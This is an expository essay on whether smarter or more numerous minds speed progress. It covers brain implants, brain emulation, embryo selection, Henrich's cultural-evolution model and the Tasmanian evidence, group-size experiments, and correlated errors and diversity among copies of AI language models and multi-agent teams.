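A brain-computer interface records signals from brain cells, and a program translates them into words or movements. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that did this for a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly. As she tried to say sentences, it turned her brain signals into text at 62 words per minute, getting about a quarter of the words wrong with a large vocabulary. This was a remarkable result for her, but people ordinarily talk at about 160 words per minute, so a healthy person would gain nothing from the system.

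Yudkowsky and Soares explain why it is hard to go further. Screens already send information into the brain quickly, because the visual cortex is very good at taking in words. To improve on screens, an implant would have to connect new knowledge to the beliefs and skills a person already has, and scientists do not know how the brain stores any of these. Implants would also have to improve on existing output devices, such as keyboards and steering wheels, which work well and are cheap.

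Implants in 2026 mostly restore lost abilities. Surgeons have to open the skull to place the most precise ones, which risks bleeding and infection. A paralyzed person may gladly accept that risk, but a healthy person probably should not. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that if an implant ever let someone absorb a textbook in a minute, an AI could do it 10,000 times faster.

### Copying a brain into a computer

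Whole brain emulation would reproduce a particular brain as a computer program. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, scientists would need to be able to record what brain cells do, map how the cells connect, and build a working model from both.

The task grows with the number of neurons in the brain. The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, an adult fruit fly about 140,000, a mouse 70 million and a human 86 billion, according to State of Brain Emulation Report (2025). Researchers have mapped the whole brain of the worm and of the fly, but a human brain has more than 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's.

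Mapping brains is getting cheaper. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging and another $7 billion to $21 billion to pay people to correct the computer's tracing of the connections (Schons, *Building Brains on a Computer*). Human proofreading thus accounted for over 95 percent of the total, and AI can increasingly do this work. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* says that mapping one neuron cost about $16,000 in 1986 and that the cost could approach $1 by 2030. At that price, mapping a human brain would cost $86 billion.

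A map of the brain's connections is not enough to emulate a mind, because it doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes as a person learns. According to the same summary, the main barrier to better models is a shortage of good experimental data, more than hardware or algorithms. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so the effects of doing so can't yet be measured.

A working brain emulation would share the advantages of other digital minds in speed, copying and undoing failed changes. These abilities also bring risks. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes an uploaded person as both very powerful and cut off from the rest of humanity. Its author still expects such a person to be mostly on humanity's side, and thinks the harm would come from the research leading up to emulation. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly worry that work on brain implants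 might give AI researchers a half-understood account of how brains store thoughts, which they could learn to use before biologists had finished it.

### What five points would do

A gain of 5 IQ points is hard to notice in one person. The same gain matters more across a whole population, because very high scores are rare and a small rise in the average moves many people past a high threshold.

If the average IQ rose from 100 to 105 and the standard deviation stayed at 15, people with IQs above 145 would become about 2.8 times as common. Their number would rise from about 1,350 in a million to about 3,830, because 145 would be only 2.67 standard deviations above average instead of 3. People above 130 would become about 2.1 times as common, and people above 160 almost four times.

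All this assumes that everyone gains. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that 2 to 3 percent of babies in the United States are born through IVF, which costs about $15,000 per attempt before any genetic tests. If 2.5 percent of babies gained 5 IQ points and the others gained nothing, the number of people above 145 would rise from about 1,350 to about 1,410 in a million, an increase of less than 5 percent. Free IVF could raise the share of babies born this way, but the hormones and surgery would still deter many women.

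More high scorers would also not necessarily mean more discoveries. Most people with an IQ above 145 do not become scientists, and a country that trained and paid more of the ones it already has to do science might gain as much as it would from selection, and sooner.

### The wait for selected children

A child whose parents select an embryo in late 2026 will be born in 2027. She will probably not do her own research until she is 20 to 30, between 2047 and 2057. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* accordingly predicted significant but probably not drastic effects over the following 50 years, and larger effects if several generations used selection.

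AI may not leave that much time. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI (2026) aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, when the child would be less than a year old. Companies have reasons to be optimistic about their own plans. The median expert forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is much later, with artificial general intelligence arriving around 2050 if it arrives this century. By then she would be about 23 and perhaps starting graduate school. Iterated selection would make a bigger difference to each child, but scientists would first need years to make the method work, and the child would still have to grow up.

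Embryo selection can therefore affect how people handle advanced AI only if AI progresses slowly or governments stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, which is why they want a shutdown first. People who doubt a shutdown will happen have less reason to count on enhancement, whatever they think of its ethics. Drugs, schooling and implants could help adults already doing research, but their measured effects are small.

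### Who does the improving

Most of these routes are forms of collective improvement. A selected child owes her improvement to other people. Her parents choose her embryo using a score that researchers calculated from the DNA of hundreds of thousands of strangers, at a clinic that depends on decades of other people's work. She might grow up to devise a better score, so the process can feed back into itself, but each round would take about 30 years. By Yudkowsky's own reasoning about how soon the next round can begin, that is far too slow. At 5 IQ points per round, it would be slower even than the Flynn effect, which raised test results by about 9 points in 30 years.

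A researcher who took a drug to help her design a better drug would be closer to self-improvement, but she would soon reach the limits of what drugs can do. Only an emulated person could rework her own mind repeatedly, and she would no longer have the biological brain that made enhancing humans seem safer. She would also be just one mind, and her first attempts to edit herself might damage the values that Yudkowsky and Soares count on.

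Enhancement may also add fewer new kinds of thinker than its supporters hope. Parents who choose among their own embryos get a child they could have had anyway, and if they all use the same score, their children will be slightly more alike in the traits it measures. Iterated selection could make this worse by producing children who are closely related to one another. The scores are also based on IQ tests and similar measures, so they favor people who are good at problems that existing thinkers know how to set and mark. Someone who could see what every other human misses might not score unusually well on such a test.

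## Do more minds make faster progress? Evidence from history and the laboratory

A society can get more good ideas by making people cleverer or by having more people who learn from one another. If progress depends on people learning from one another, large, well-connected populations should advance faster than small, isolated ones. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made this prediction precise in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), where he tried to explain why the people of Tasmania had so few kinds of tools when Europeans arrived.

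### Henrich's model

Suppose N people make fishing nets with varying skill. In every generation, all the learners try to copy the best net maker of the generation before. Most end up worse than the person they copied, but a few do better through luck or by stumbling on an improvement. Average skill rises if the best person is far enough above average to make up for what learners usually lose in copying.

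Two quantities describe the copying. The first, α, is how far a typical learner falls short of the best person, so it is large for skills that are hard to learn. The second, β, is how much learners' results vary. Henrich assumes that skills follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. The average of this curve lies 0.577β above its peak. The change in average skill then follows in four steps:

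1. If the peak is at a, the average skill is a + 0.577β.
2. The best of N people has an expected skill of a + β(0.577 + ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm. The best person is therefore β ln N above the average.
3. The learners' results peak at α below the best person, so on average they fall short by α − 0.577β.
4. Subtracting this loss from the best person's lead gives the change in average skill per generation:

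change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

With an α of 7, a β of 1 and 1,000 people, the best person is about 6.9 units above average. Learners fall about 6.4 units short of the best, so the average rises by about 0.5 units. Skill neither rises nor falls when the two terms cancel, which happens at a critical population of

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

The table applies these formulas to three skills, with β set at 1.

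| α/β | Critical population | Change with 4,000 people | Change with 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 616 | +1.9 | +0.5 |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.1 | −1.5 |

If a population falls from 4,000 to 1,000, people keep improving at the easiest skill, though more slowly, but start to lose the moderately difficult one. Someone may occasionally reinvent a lost technique, but too few people can copy it well enough to preserve it.

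Because the formula contains the logarithm of N, every tenfold increase in population adds the same amount, 2.3β per generation. Going from 1,000 people to 10,000 helps as much as going from 1 million to 10 million. Henrich's model supports the view that progress depends on numbers, but each additional person adds less than the one before. Progress in the model also depends on variety, because if all learners made exactly the same mistakes, β would be zero and no number of them would produce an improvement.

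In the model, skill can rise or fall forever, which the anthropologist Alex Mesoudi calls unrealistic in his tutorial *Model 9*. He suggests that skills become harder to copy as they improve. If so, α grows until it cancels the gains, and a larger population reaches a higher plateau instead of improving forever. Each doubling of the population would raise the α/β it can sustain by only about 0.7.

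### What happened in Tasmania

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from the rest of Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact. Men and women did different work, and children and old people were not learning new techniques, so he puts N at 800 to 1,000. According to the table, the Tasmanians should have kept skills with an α/β of 7 and lost those with an α/β of 8.

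The Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools. People across the strait, 200 kilometers to the north, had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and barbed fishing spears. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every 15 from about 4,000 years ago, and none from the last 3,500 years. Fish bones also disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago. The Tasmanians' stone tools became somewhat finer, though, which fits Henrich's prediction that a small population can lose difficult skills while improving easy ones.

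Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave up fishing and warm clothing because these weren't worth the trouble in their climate. Henrich answers by comparing them with the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, who lived in a similar climate and also hunted seals and birds. The Fuegians had nets, bows, sewn clothing and bone-tipped arrows that took 14 steps to make. They were also at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in touch with larger groups to the north.

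The main critique of Henrich's model comes from Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They point out that bone points are the only artifacts the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Bone points are also easy to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians kept making woven baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make. If a shrinking population loses its most difficult skills first, bone points should have been among the last things the Tasmanians stopped making.

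This is a serious objection. Henrich allows that the Tasmanians may never have had some of the missing tools, which he considers just as puzzling as losing them. But people on the mainland may have invented some of those tools after the sea separated the two groups, which would be evidence that larger populations invent more, not that small ones forget. In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016), a reply to the critics, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and argued that little in the theory depends on it.

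Vaesen and colleagues also question how the model's learners choose whom to copy. In their simulations, population size made no difference if people learned only from their parents or copied whatever was most common, and several studies suggest that children in small societies learn mainly from their parents. Henrich had already considered a mixture in which people copy the best person a fraction p of the time and a parent otherwise. The change in skill is then p times as large, but the critical population stays the same. Henrich and colleagues add that hunter-gatherers often learn from their parents and then switch to someone more successful. Aka children in central Africa, for example, also learn from great hunters. This reply answers the claim that population size has no effect, though if people copied the best only a tenth of the time, progress would be ten times slower.

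### Toolkits on other islands

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested the idea on ten Pacific island groups in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010). They counted each group's kinds of fishing tools and the working parts in each tool. In an example from the writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef has one part and a baited crab trap has 16. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tools. Tonga had 55 for 17,500 people, and Hawaii had 71 for 275,000. Hawaii had almost 16 times as many people as Tonga but only about 30 percent more kinds of tools, so population made much less difference at the top of the range, as the logarithm in Henrich's model would suggest. The Trobriand Islands fit less well, with only 19 kinds for about 8,000 people.

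Vaesen and colleagues accepted only those wider comparisons that also considered another explanation, such as the risk of running out of food. Of the eight they found, only two supported an effect of population, one of them the Pacific study. Neither accounted for specialization. A large society can support full-time canoe builders, who get better because they practice more, and that could produce the same pattern without Henrich's mechanism.

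The results differ by how people get their food. Mark Collard, one of the critics, had found an effect with other colleagues in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013). Among 40 groups of farmers and herders, population accounted for 27 percent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 percent in the total number of parts, and the risk of food shortages did not explain the relationship. But *Tool use as adaptation* reports that Collard's team found risk to be the better predictor among hunter-gatherers in North America, where people who could starve if a hunt failed had more elaborate equipment.

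Henrich and colleagues reply that what matters is how many people share information, not how many belong to one tribe, and that North American groups were in constant contact with their neighbors. A band of 300 that meets ten similar bands every summer may draw on the ideas of about 3,000 other people. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, since anyone can explain a failed prediction by saying that the number of people sharing information was different. Counting is difficult even within one group. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* shows that if many people learn from one teacher, the effective population can be much smaller than the number of people.

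### Population and growth over the long run

The economist Michael Kremer (1993) applied a similar idea to the whole of human history in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. He assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people should then improve technology twice as fast. Until about two centuries ago, better technology mostly allowed more people to survive instead of making them richer, so population rose along with technology. Together these assumptions imply that the population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size:

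growth per year = k × P²

Here P is the population and k is a constant. A population of 200 million should grow at twice the annual percentage rate of one of 100 million. This is hyperbolic growth, as in Bostrom's formula when recalcitrance falls. It roughly fits the record until the 1960s, when population was growing by about 2 percent a year, faster than ever before. Since then the growth rate has halved, even though the population has more than doubled. Kremer attributes this to people having fewer children once they become rich enough. Ideas also seem to have become harder to find, so a constant k may not suit modern research.

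A rising population might be the result of better technology and not its cause. Kremer therefore compared regions that rising seas had separated for about 10,000 years. If more people produce more inventions, the larger regions, which started with more people, should have invented more and supported denser populations by the time Europeans reconnected them. Around 1500, Europe, Asia and Africa together had about 4.9 people per square kilometer, the Americas had 0.4 and Australia had 0.03. The population of Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania, had died out.

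This is fairly good evidence for something that nobody could test by experiment. Tasmania doesn't fit the order, though. Henrich's figure of 4,000 people gives it 0.06 people per square kilometer, about twice Australia's density, perhaps because so much of Australia is desert. Europe and Asia also had more wild plants and animals that people could domesticate, which could explain part of their lead. With only a handful of regions, nobody can separate this advantage from the effect of having more people.

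### Groups in the laboratory

Experimenters can randomly assign people to large or small groups, so any consistent difference between the groups comes from their size. *Bigger groups make better tools*, in Science News Explores, reports that Maxime Derex and colleagues did this in 2013 with 366 male students. Groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 played a computer game in which they saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a complicated fishing net, then tried to make and improve their own. Between attempts, players knew each member's score and could look at one other member's design. Larger groups improved their designs more often and were less likely to lose the ability to make the net.

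Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalyzed the same data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. Derex and colleagues rejected this conclusion. It isn't obvious how to compare groups of different sizes fairly. Suppose each player has a 10 percent chance of finding an improvement. Someone will find it in 81 percent of groups of 16, but in only 19 percent of pairs. Yet eight separate pairs also contain 16 people, so the chance that at least one of them finds it is also 81 percent. The advantage of a group of 16 is that the other 15 can copy the improvement.

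In *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, Kempe and Mesoudi divided 80 participants into chains to work on jigsaw puzzles, with each generation taking over the previous one's work. Chains with three people per generation made more progress than chains with one.

In *Sociality influences cultural complexity* (2014), Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues varied how many people each learner could copy. Participants recreated a picture with unfamiliar image-editing software, then left instructions for the next generation. Some could learn from one person in the previous generation, and others from five. After ten generations, the worst participant with five teachers did better than the best with one. In a second experiment, the first generation learned to tie difficult climbing knots, and the skill declined more slowly when learners could copy five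 people instead of one.

An experiment with paper planes had the opposite result. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) asked 543 students to make planes that would fly as far as possible. Each student inspected planes from one, two or four members of the previous generation before building their own. The table shows how much farther the eighth generation's planes flew than the first's.

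| Planes each student inspected | Change in flight distance |
|---|---|
| One | +1.21 meters |
| Two | +0.22 meters |
| Four | −0.23 meters |

Only the first of these changes was statistically significant. The larger groups had the advantages that Henrich's model predicts, since their planes varied more and the best of the first generation's planes flew farther. But students in the larger groups made poorer use of these advantages. Fay and colleagues had a judge compare photographs of 1,449 pairs of planes, and found that students who could look at more planes had copied them less closely. People can hold only about four pieces of information in mind at once, and four planes, with their distances and folding methods, involve more than that.

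These experiments probably disagree because Derex's and Muthukrishna's participants could pick the best example and ignore the rest, while Fay's had to look at everything. More minds therefore seem to help when people can tell which of them to learn from. Fay and colleagues suspect that the limit is human memory, and a machine without that limit might be able to compare thousands of designs.

In a fourth condition, students worked alone and built eight planes each. They improved by 1.38 meters, about as much as the chains that passed on one plane at a time. The comparison is not quite fair, because each student in a chain built only one plane, but it does show that a lone person with more practice can sometimes match several people working in sequence.

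### Groups that are only partly connected

People who see one another's work immediately may all adopt the same early success and stop looking for alternatives. Derex and Boyd tested this in 2016 with groups of six, who combined ingredients to discover chemical compounds in a computer game. The game had three levels, because some discoveries depended on earlier ones. According to *Collective minds*, a review of research on networks, some groups worked together throughout, while others split into three pairs that exchanged members twice. The groups that split up advanced further through the levels. Their pairs had tried different routes, and members who moved could combine what each pair had found.

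Hunter-gatherers often live similarly, in small camps that exchange members and visitors. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes a study of the BaYaka of central Africa, who use 32 medicinal plants although no individual in the study knew them all. Too little contact would stop camps from combining their knowledge, so some intermediate amount probably works best. Simulations in *Cultural selection shapes network structure* suggest the same trade-off. Better-connected groups became more proficient but kept fewer skills.

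These experiments show that group size and connections can affect progress, but they are much weaker evidence about how large the effect is outside the laboratory. A session lasts an hour or two, while a canoe builder may need years to learn his craft. The groups have at most a few dozen members, so nobody has tested whether 10,000 people do better than 1,000. Participants also learn their scores immediately, whereas someone who tries a new farming method may wait a season and still not know whether the method or the weather made the difference.

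The results also depend on how much the experimenter lets people see. *The foundations of the human cultural niche* describes a computer game in which players who saw which resources others had combined could easily reproduce a tool, while those who saw less had to work out the missing steps. An experimenter can therefore make α large or small by changing the instructions.

### Would someone else have found it?

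Exceptional individuals are important in Henrich's model because everyone copies the best person. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton tried to determine how much progress would slow down without such people. He and Elinor Barber studied 264 discoveries that two or more people had made independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, 17 had four, and 17 had between five and nine. Merton concluded that most discoveries become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge exists.

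Merton still saw a role for genius, since in his view an exceptional mind does the work of a large group of good ones. He found that the physicist Lord Kelvin had a part in at least 32 multiple discoveries, and that about 30 other people, some of them very distinguished, were also involved in them. Without Kelvin, the world would probably still have had these discoveries, but it would have taken many people to make them.

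Yet a discovery can be within many people's reach and still not happen for a long time. Derek de Solla Price illustrated this in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) with 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach for one of 1,000 apples. By chance, about 368 apples would have no man reaching for them, 368 would have one, 184 would have two, 61 would have three and 15 would have four. The numbers of multiple discoveries in Merton's study fall off in much the same way. If discoveries are like this, more people find more, but with diminishing returns. The first 1,000 men would pick about 632 apples, and another 1,000 would add only about 233.

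In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay and colleagues studied how the unexpected deaths of 112 eminent life scientists affected their coauthors. The coauthors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover, so they had evidently lost something that no one else could replace.

The effect on whole fields was different. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin followed the specialties of 452 stars who died while still active. After a star's death, former collaborators published about a fifth fewer papers in the specialty, but scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8 percent more. The newcomers drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Few of the stars had controlled grants or journals, so outsiders may have been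 reluctant to challenge them. This is some of the best evidence that a brilliant mind can hold back others who think differently. It doesn't show that the fields would have been better off without the stars, because the newcomers built on specialties that the stars had helped to create.

### Clever groups and large teams

How well a group does also depends on how its members work together. For *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues tested 699 people in groups of two to five on puzzles, brainstorming, negotiation and other tasks. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest, much as individuals do on the parts of an IQ test. A single factor accounted for more than 40 percent of the differences in the groups' scores. This factor was only weakly correlated with the average intelligence of a group's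 members or the intelligence of its most intelligent member. Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and if no one dominated the conversation.

Others have found this hard to confirm. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) reanalyzed data from several studies and found little support for a general factor. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) ran new experiments in which members' own IQs explained most of the differences between groups. In 2021, Woolley and her colleagues responded with a much larger analysis of 22 studies and 5,279 people. They again found a general factor, and how a group collaborated predicted its score better than its members' individual skill did. Since the evidence conflicts, the safest conclusion is that ability and cooperation both matter, but how much each contributes remains unsettled.

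In research, larger teams may do different work and not just more of it. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019). They measured how far a paper displaced the work it was based on:

disruption = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

A paper's score is (i − j)/(i + j + k), where i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its sources, j is the number that cite both, and k is the number that cite only its sources. If those numbers are 10, 5 and 5, the paper scores 0.25. The score runs from −1, for work that others treat as an extension of what came before, to 1, for work that replaces it. Small teams scored higher on average, while large teams more often developed ideas that were already popular.

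The size of this effect is in doubt. Alexander Petersen and colleagues (2025) showed that scores fall automatically as reference lists get longer, and reference lists have been growing for decades. After adjusting for this, they found that larger teams had only a very small disadvantage, which reversed for teams of eight or more. Small teams may still be better at starting new lines of work, but the citation record supports this less clearly than it seemed to in 2019.

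A field experiment suggests that an AI system can sometimes take a colleague's place. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas, either alone or in pairs, with or without an AI model. Pairs without AI produced solutions 0.24 standard deviations better than those of people working alone without AI. The improvement over the same baseline was 0.37 for people working alone with AI and 0.39 for pairs with AI, so a human partner added almost nothing once AI was available. However, the task was short, and the experiment did not test whether the ideas would succeed as products.

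AI may make individual scientists more productive but science as a whole less varied. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, by Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and colleagues (2026), analyzed about 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but the range of topics in research that used AI was about 5 percent narrower. Productive scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, so AI may not have caused the whole difference in output. In terms of Henrich's model, researchers who all use the same tools could make many more attempts while lowering β, the variety that makes extra attempts useful.

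## Do many copies of one mind count as many minds?

If scientists who share AI tools become more alike, a company that replaces its scientists with copies of one AI model takes this to an extreme. A million copies share one origin, but they could be counted as one mind or as a million. If they count as a million, one company could contain something like a civilization, and it would be hard to distinguish one mind improving itself from many minds improving together. If they count as one, they will all overlook the same things, and the company may get stuck however many copies it runs.

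Whether many copies of one mind count as many minds depends on what the copies are doing. They are probably least useful for checking one another's conclusions, and statisticians have a formula for how much such checks help.

### The effective number of judges

Suppose n judges each have the same chance p of answering a question correctly, and a judge scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The correlation of their errors, written ρ, is 0 if one judge's mistake makes another's no more likely, and 1 if the judges are always wrong together. The formula then follows in four steps:

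1. One judge's score has a variance of p(1 − p).
2. If the judges are independent, their average score has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. This shrinks toward zero as n grows, so a large panel is very reliable.
3. If their errors are correlated, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ.
4. A smaller panel of independent judges would have the same variance, and the size of that panel is the effective number of judges:

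effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 1,000 copies of a model with a ρ of 0.3, the effective number of judges is 1,000/300.7, or about 3.3. For ten people with a ρ of 0.1, it is 10/1.9, or about 5.3. The table gives the effective number for other invented cases.

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | 10 judges | 1,000 judges | 1 million judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
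| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which applies the formula to panels of AI judges, notes that the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. So if ρ is 0.3, going from 1,000 copies to a million adds almost nothing, while reducing ρ to 0.1 would triple the limit. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) concludes from the same mathematics that a system should examine the judges' reasoning instead of just counting their answers.

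The formula measures only how independent the judges are. Three excellent judges may well be more accurate than five poor ones, so the ten people in the example beat the 1,000 copies only if each person is about as accurate as each copy.

### What identical workers can still do

Many jobs don't require independent opinions. A thousand copies can read a thousand different papers in the time one copy takes to read one, and it doesn't matter that every copy would read a given paper the same way. Thompson's point about house painters also applies, since identical workers can paint different walls.

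Copies can also help with a search if there is a way to recognize the right answer. If one attempt at a proof has a 1 percent chance of success, 100 attempts have about a 63 percent chance of producing a proof, and 1,000 attempts will almost certainly produce one. A proof-checking program can then pick it out, even if the other 999 attempts are wrong. But more attempts don't help if the model has no chance of finding the proof.

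Voting is less powerful than searching because it can only choose the model's most common answer. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), repeated answers from one model are correlated because some questions are harder for that model than others. As the number of copies grows, the accuracy of a vote approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

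Suppose a model answers one question correctly 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent of the time. When it gets either question wrong, it always gives the same wrong answer to that question. One copy gets half right on average. A vote among 1,000 copies will almost certainly be right on the first question and wrong on the second, so it also gets half right. But if no single wrong answer to the second question appears more than 20 percent of the time, the vote will almost certainly be right on both. Voting among copies can therefore correct random errors, but not a mistake that the model usually makes.

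### How alike language models are

Different companies' models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using answers to multiple-choice questions from 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. The errors were substantially correlated, especially among the more accurate models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, reports that the rate of agreement reached 60 percent on some tests. On a four-option question, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

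Kohli applied the formula to nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on the same 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would be expected.

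The majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8 percent. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. More sophisticated ways to combine the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the panel.

Kohli gives higher effective numbers for people, between 4.0 and 5.8 depending on the set of questions. This comparison probably favors people, because they also produced the answer key, so any mistake that most of them made was recorded as the right answer.

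These results help explain why more competition alone may not meet the need for outside perspectives. If rival companies' models make the same mistakes, a world with many AI companies may have only a few more independent AI judges than a world with one. Copies of a single model are presumably even more alike than Kohli's nine, though how much more must depend on how much their answers vary from one attempt to the next.

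Open questions allow more variety because they have no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked models 100 such questions, collected 50 responses to each from every model, and gave detailed results for 25 models. They measured similarity by using a program to convert each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then comparing the lists. Random pairs of responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Responses from different models to the same question averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

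Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that random pairs are a poor comparison, because any two answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary. As a baseline, they used pairs that answered the same question with different ideas, such as one metaphor of time as a river and another of time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and 20 to 32 percent scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so they were still more similar than the baseline, but by much less than the first comparison suggested.

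Jiang and colleagues also did not collect human answers to the same questions. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a group of people might also repeat themselves. Still, when Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5 percent of the 750 responses used a river, so the 750 attempts did not produce hundreds of different ideas.

### Debates and teams

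In a multi-agent debate, several copies answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The obvious alternative, called self-consistency, is to have one model answer the question repeatedly and take the most common answer. Debate uses more computing power than a single answer, so a fair test must also give self-consistency several attempts. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Smit and colleagues that debate does not reliably beat self-consistency, and that its benefits depend heavily on the task and the settings. Debate probably helps most on problems like Moshman and Geil's card puzzle, where the copies can check one another's arguments.

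Kim, Gu and colleagues tested a wider range of teams, with 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the tasks included financial analysis, web research and software repair. A single agent competed with four kinds of team:

- Independent agents worked separately, and the system joined their results without comparing them.
- Centralized teams had a coordinator that assigned work and checked it.
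- Decentralized teams had agents that debated with one another.
- Hybrid teams had both a coordinator and discussion between agents.

Teams and single agents had the same tools, instructions and total budget for reasoning. The table shows the success rates of the best and worst kinds of team as a percentage above or below a single agent's.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
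|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in a Minecraft-like game | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The average effect across all tasks and kinds of team was −0.3 percent, but the effect differed widely between tasks. In financial analysis, one agent could read a company's filings while another followed the news and a third looked at the company's operations. In the game, a single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting it. Centralized teams had one agent look up the recipe and another check the inventory, although the agent doing the crafting could already see everything it needed.

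Kim, Gu and colleagues also found that teams stopped helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time, except on the office tasks. Six kinds of task are too few to establish a general threshold. The strongest models they tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the best available. Newer models may need less help with these tasks, but they can also attempt harder ones, where teams might still help.

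The fixed budget limits what the experiment can show about very large numbers of copies. A team of four agents shared roughly the same amount of reasoning that one agent had to itself, and used some of it on messages. The results therefore support Yudkowsky's view that a given amount of computing power is often better used on one mind than on several. But a company that buys four times as much computing power can run four agents without giving the first any less.

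Communication also takes more work as a team grows. Kim, Gu and colleagues estimate that a single agent takes about seven turns to finish a task and that a team of ten would take about 157 in total. They tested no more than nine agents, and one of Google's smaller models did best with seven. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of AI agents built web applications, and the amount of text each agent had to process was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams. The amount of text doesn't measure the quality of the applications, and both studies' results could change if the work were organized better. Results from teams of eight or nine also can't show how well a million copies would cooperate.

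### One model arguing with itself

*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments on internal debate that Evans and colleagues describe. The researchers compared the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained to reason at length before answering, with that of similar models without this training on 8,262 problems. They used another AI model to count how often the reasoning included questions followed by answers, changes of perspective, conflicts between views, and reconciliation of opposing views. Most of these were much more common in the reasoning models, even after the researchers accounted for the greater length of their reasoning.

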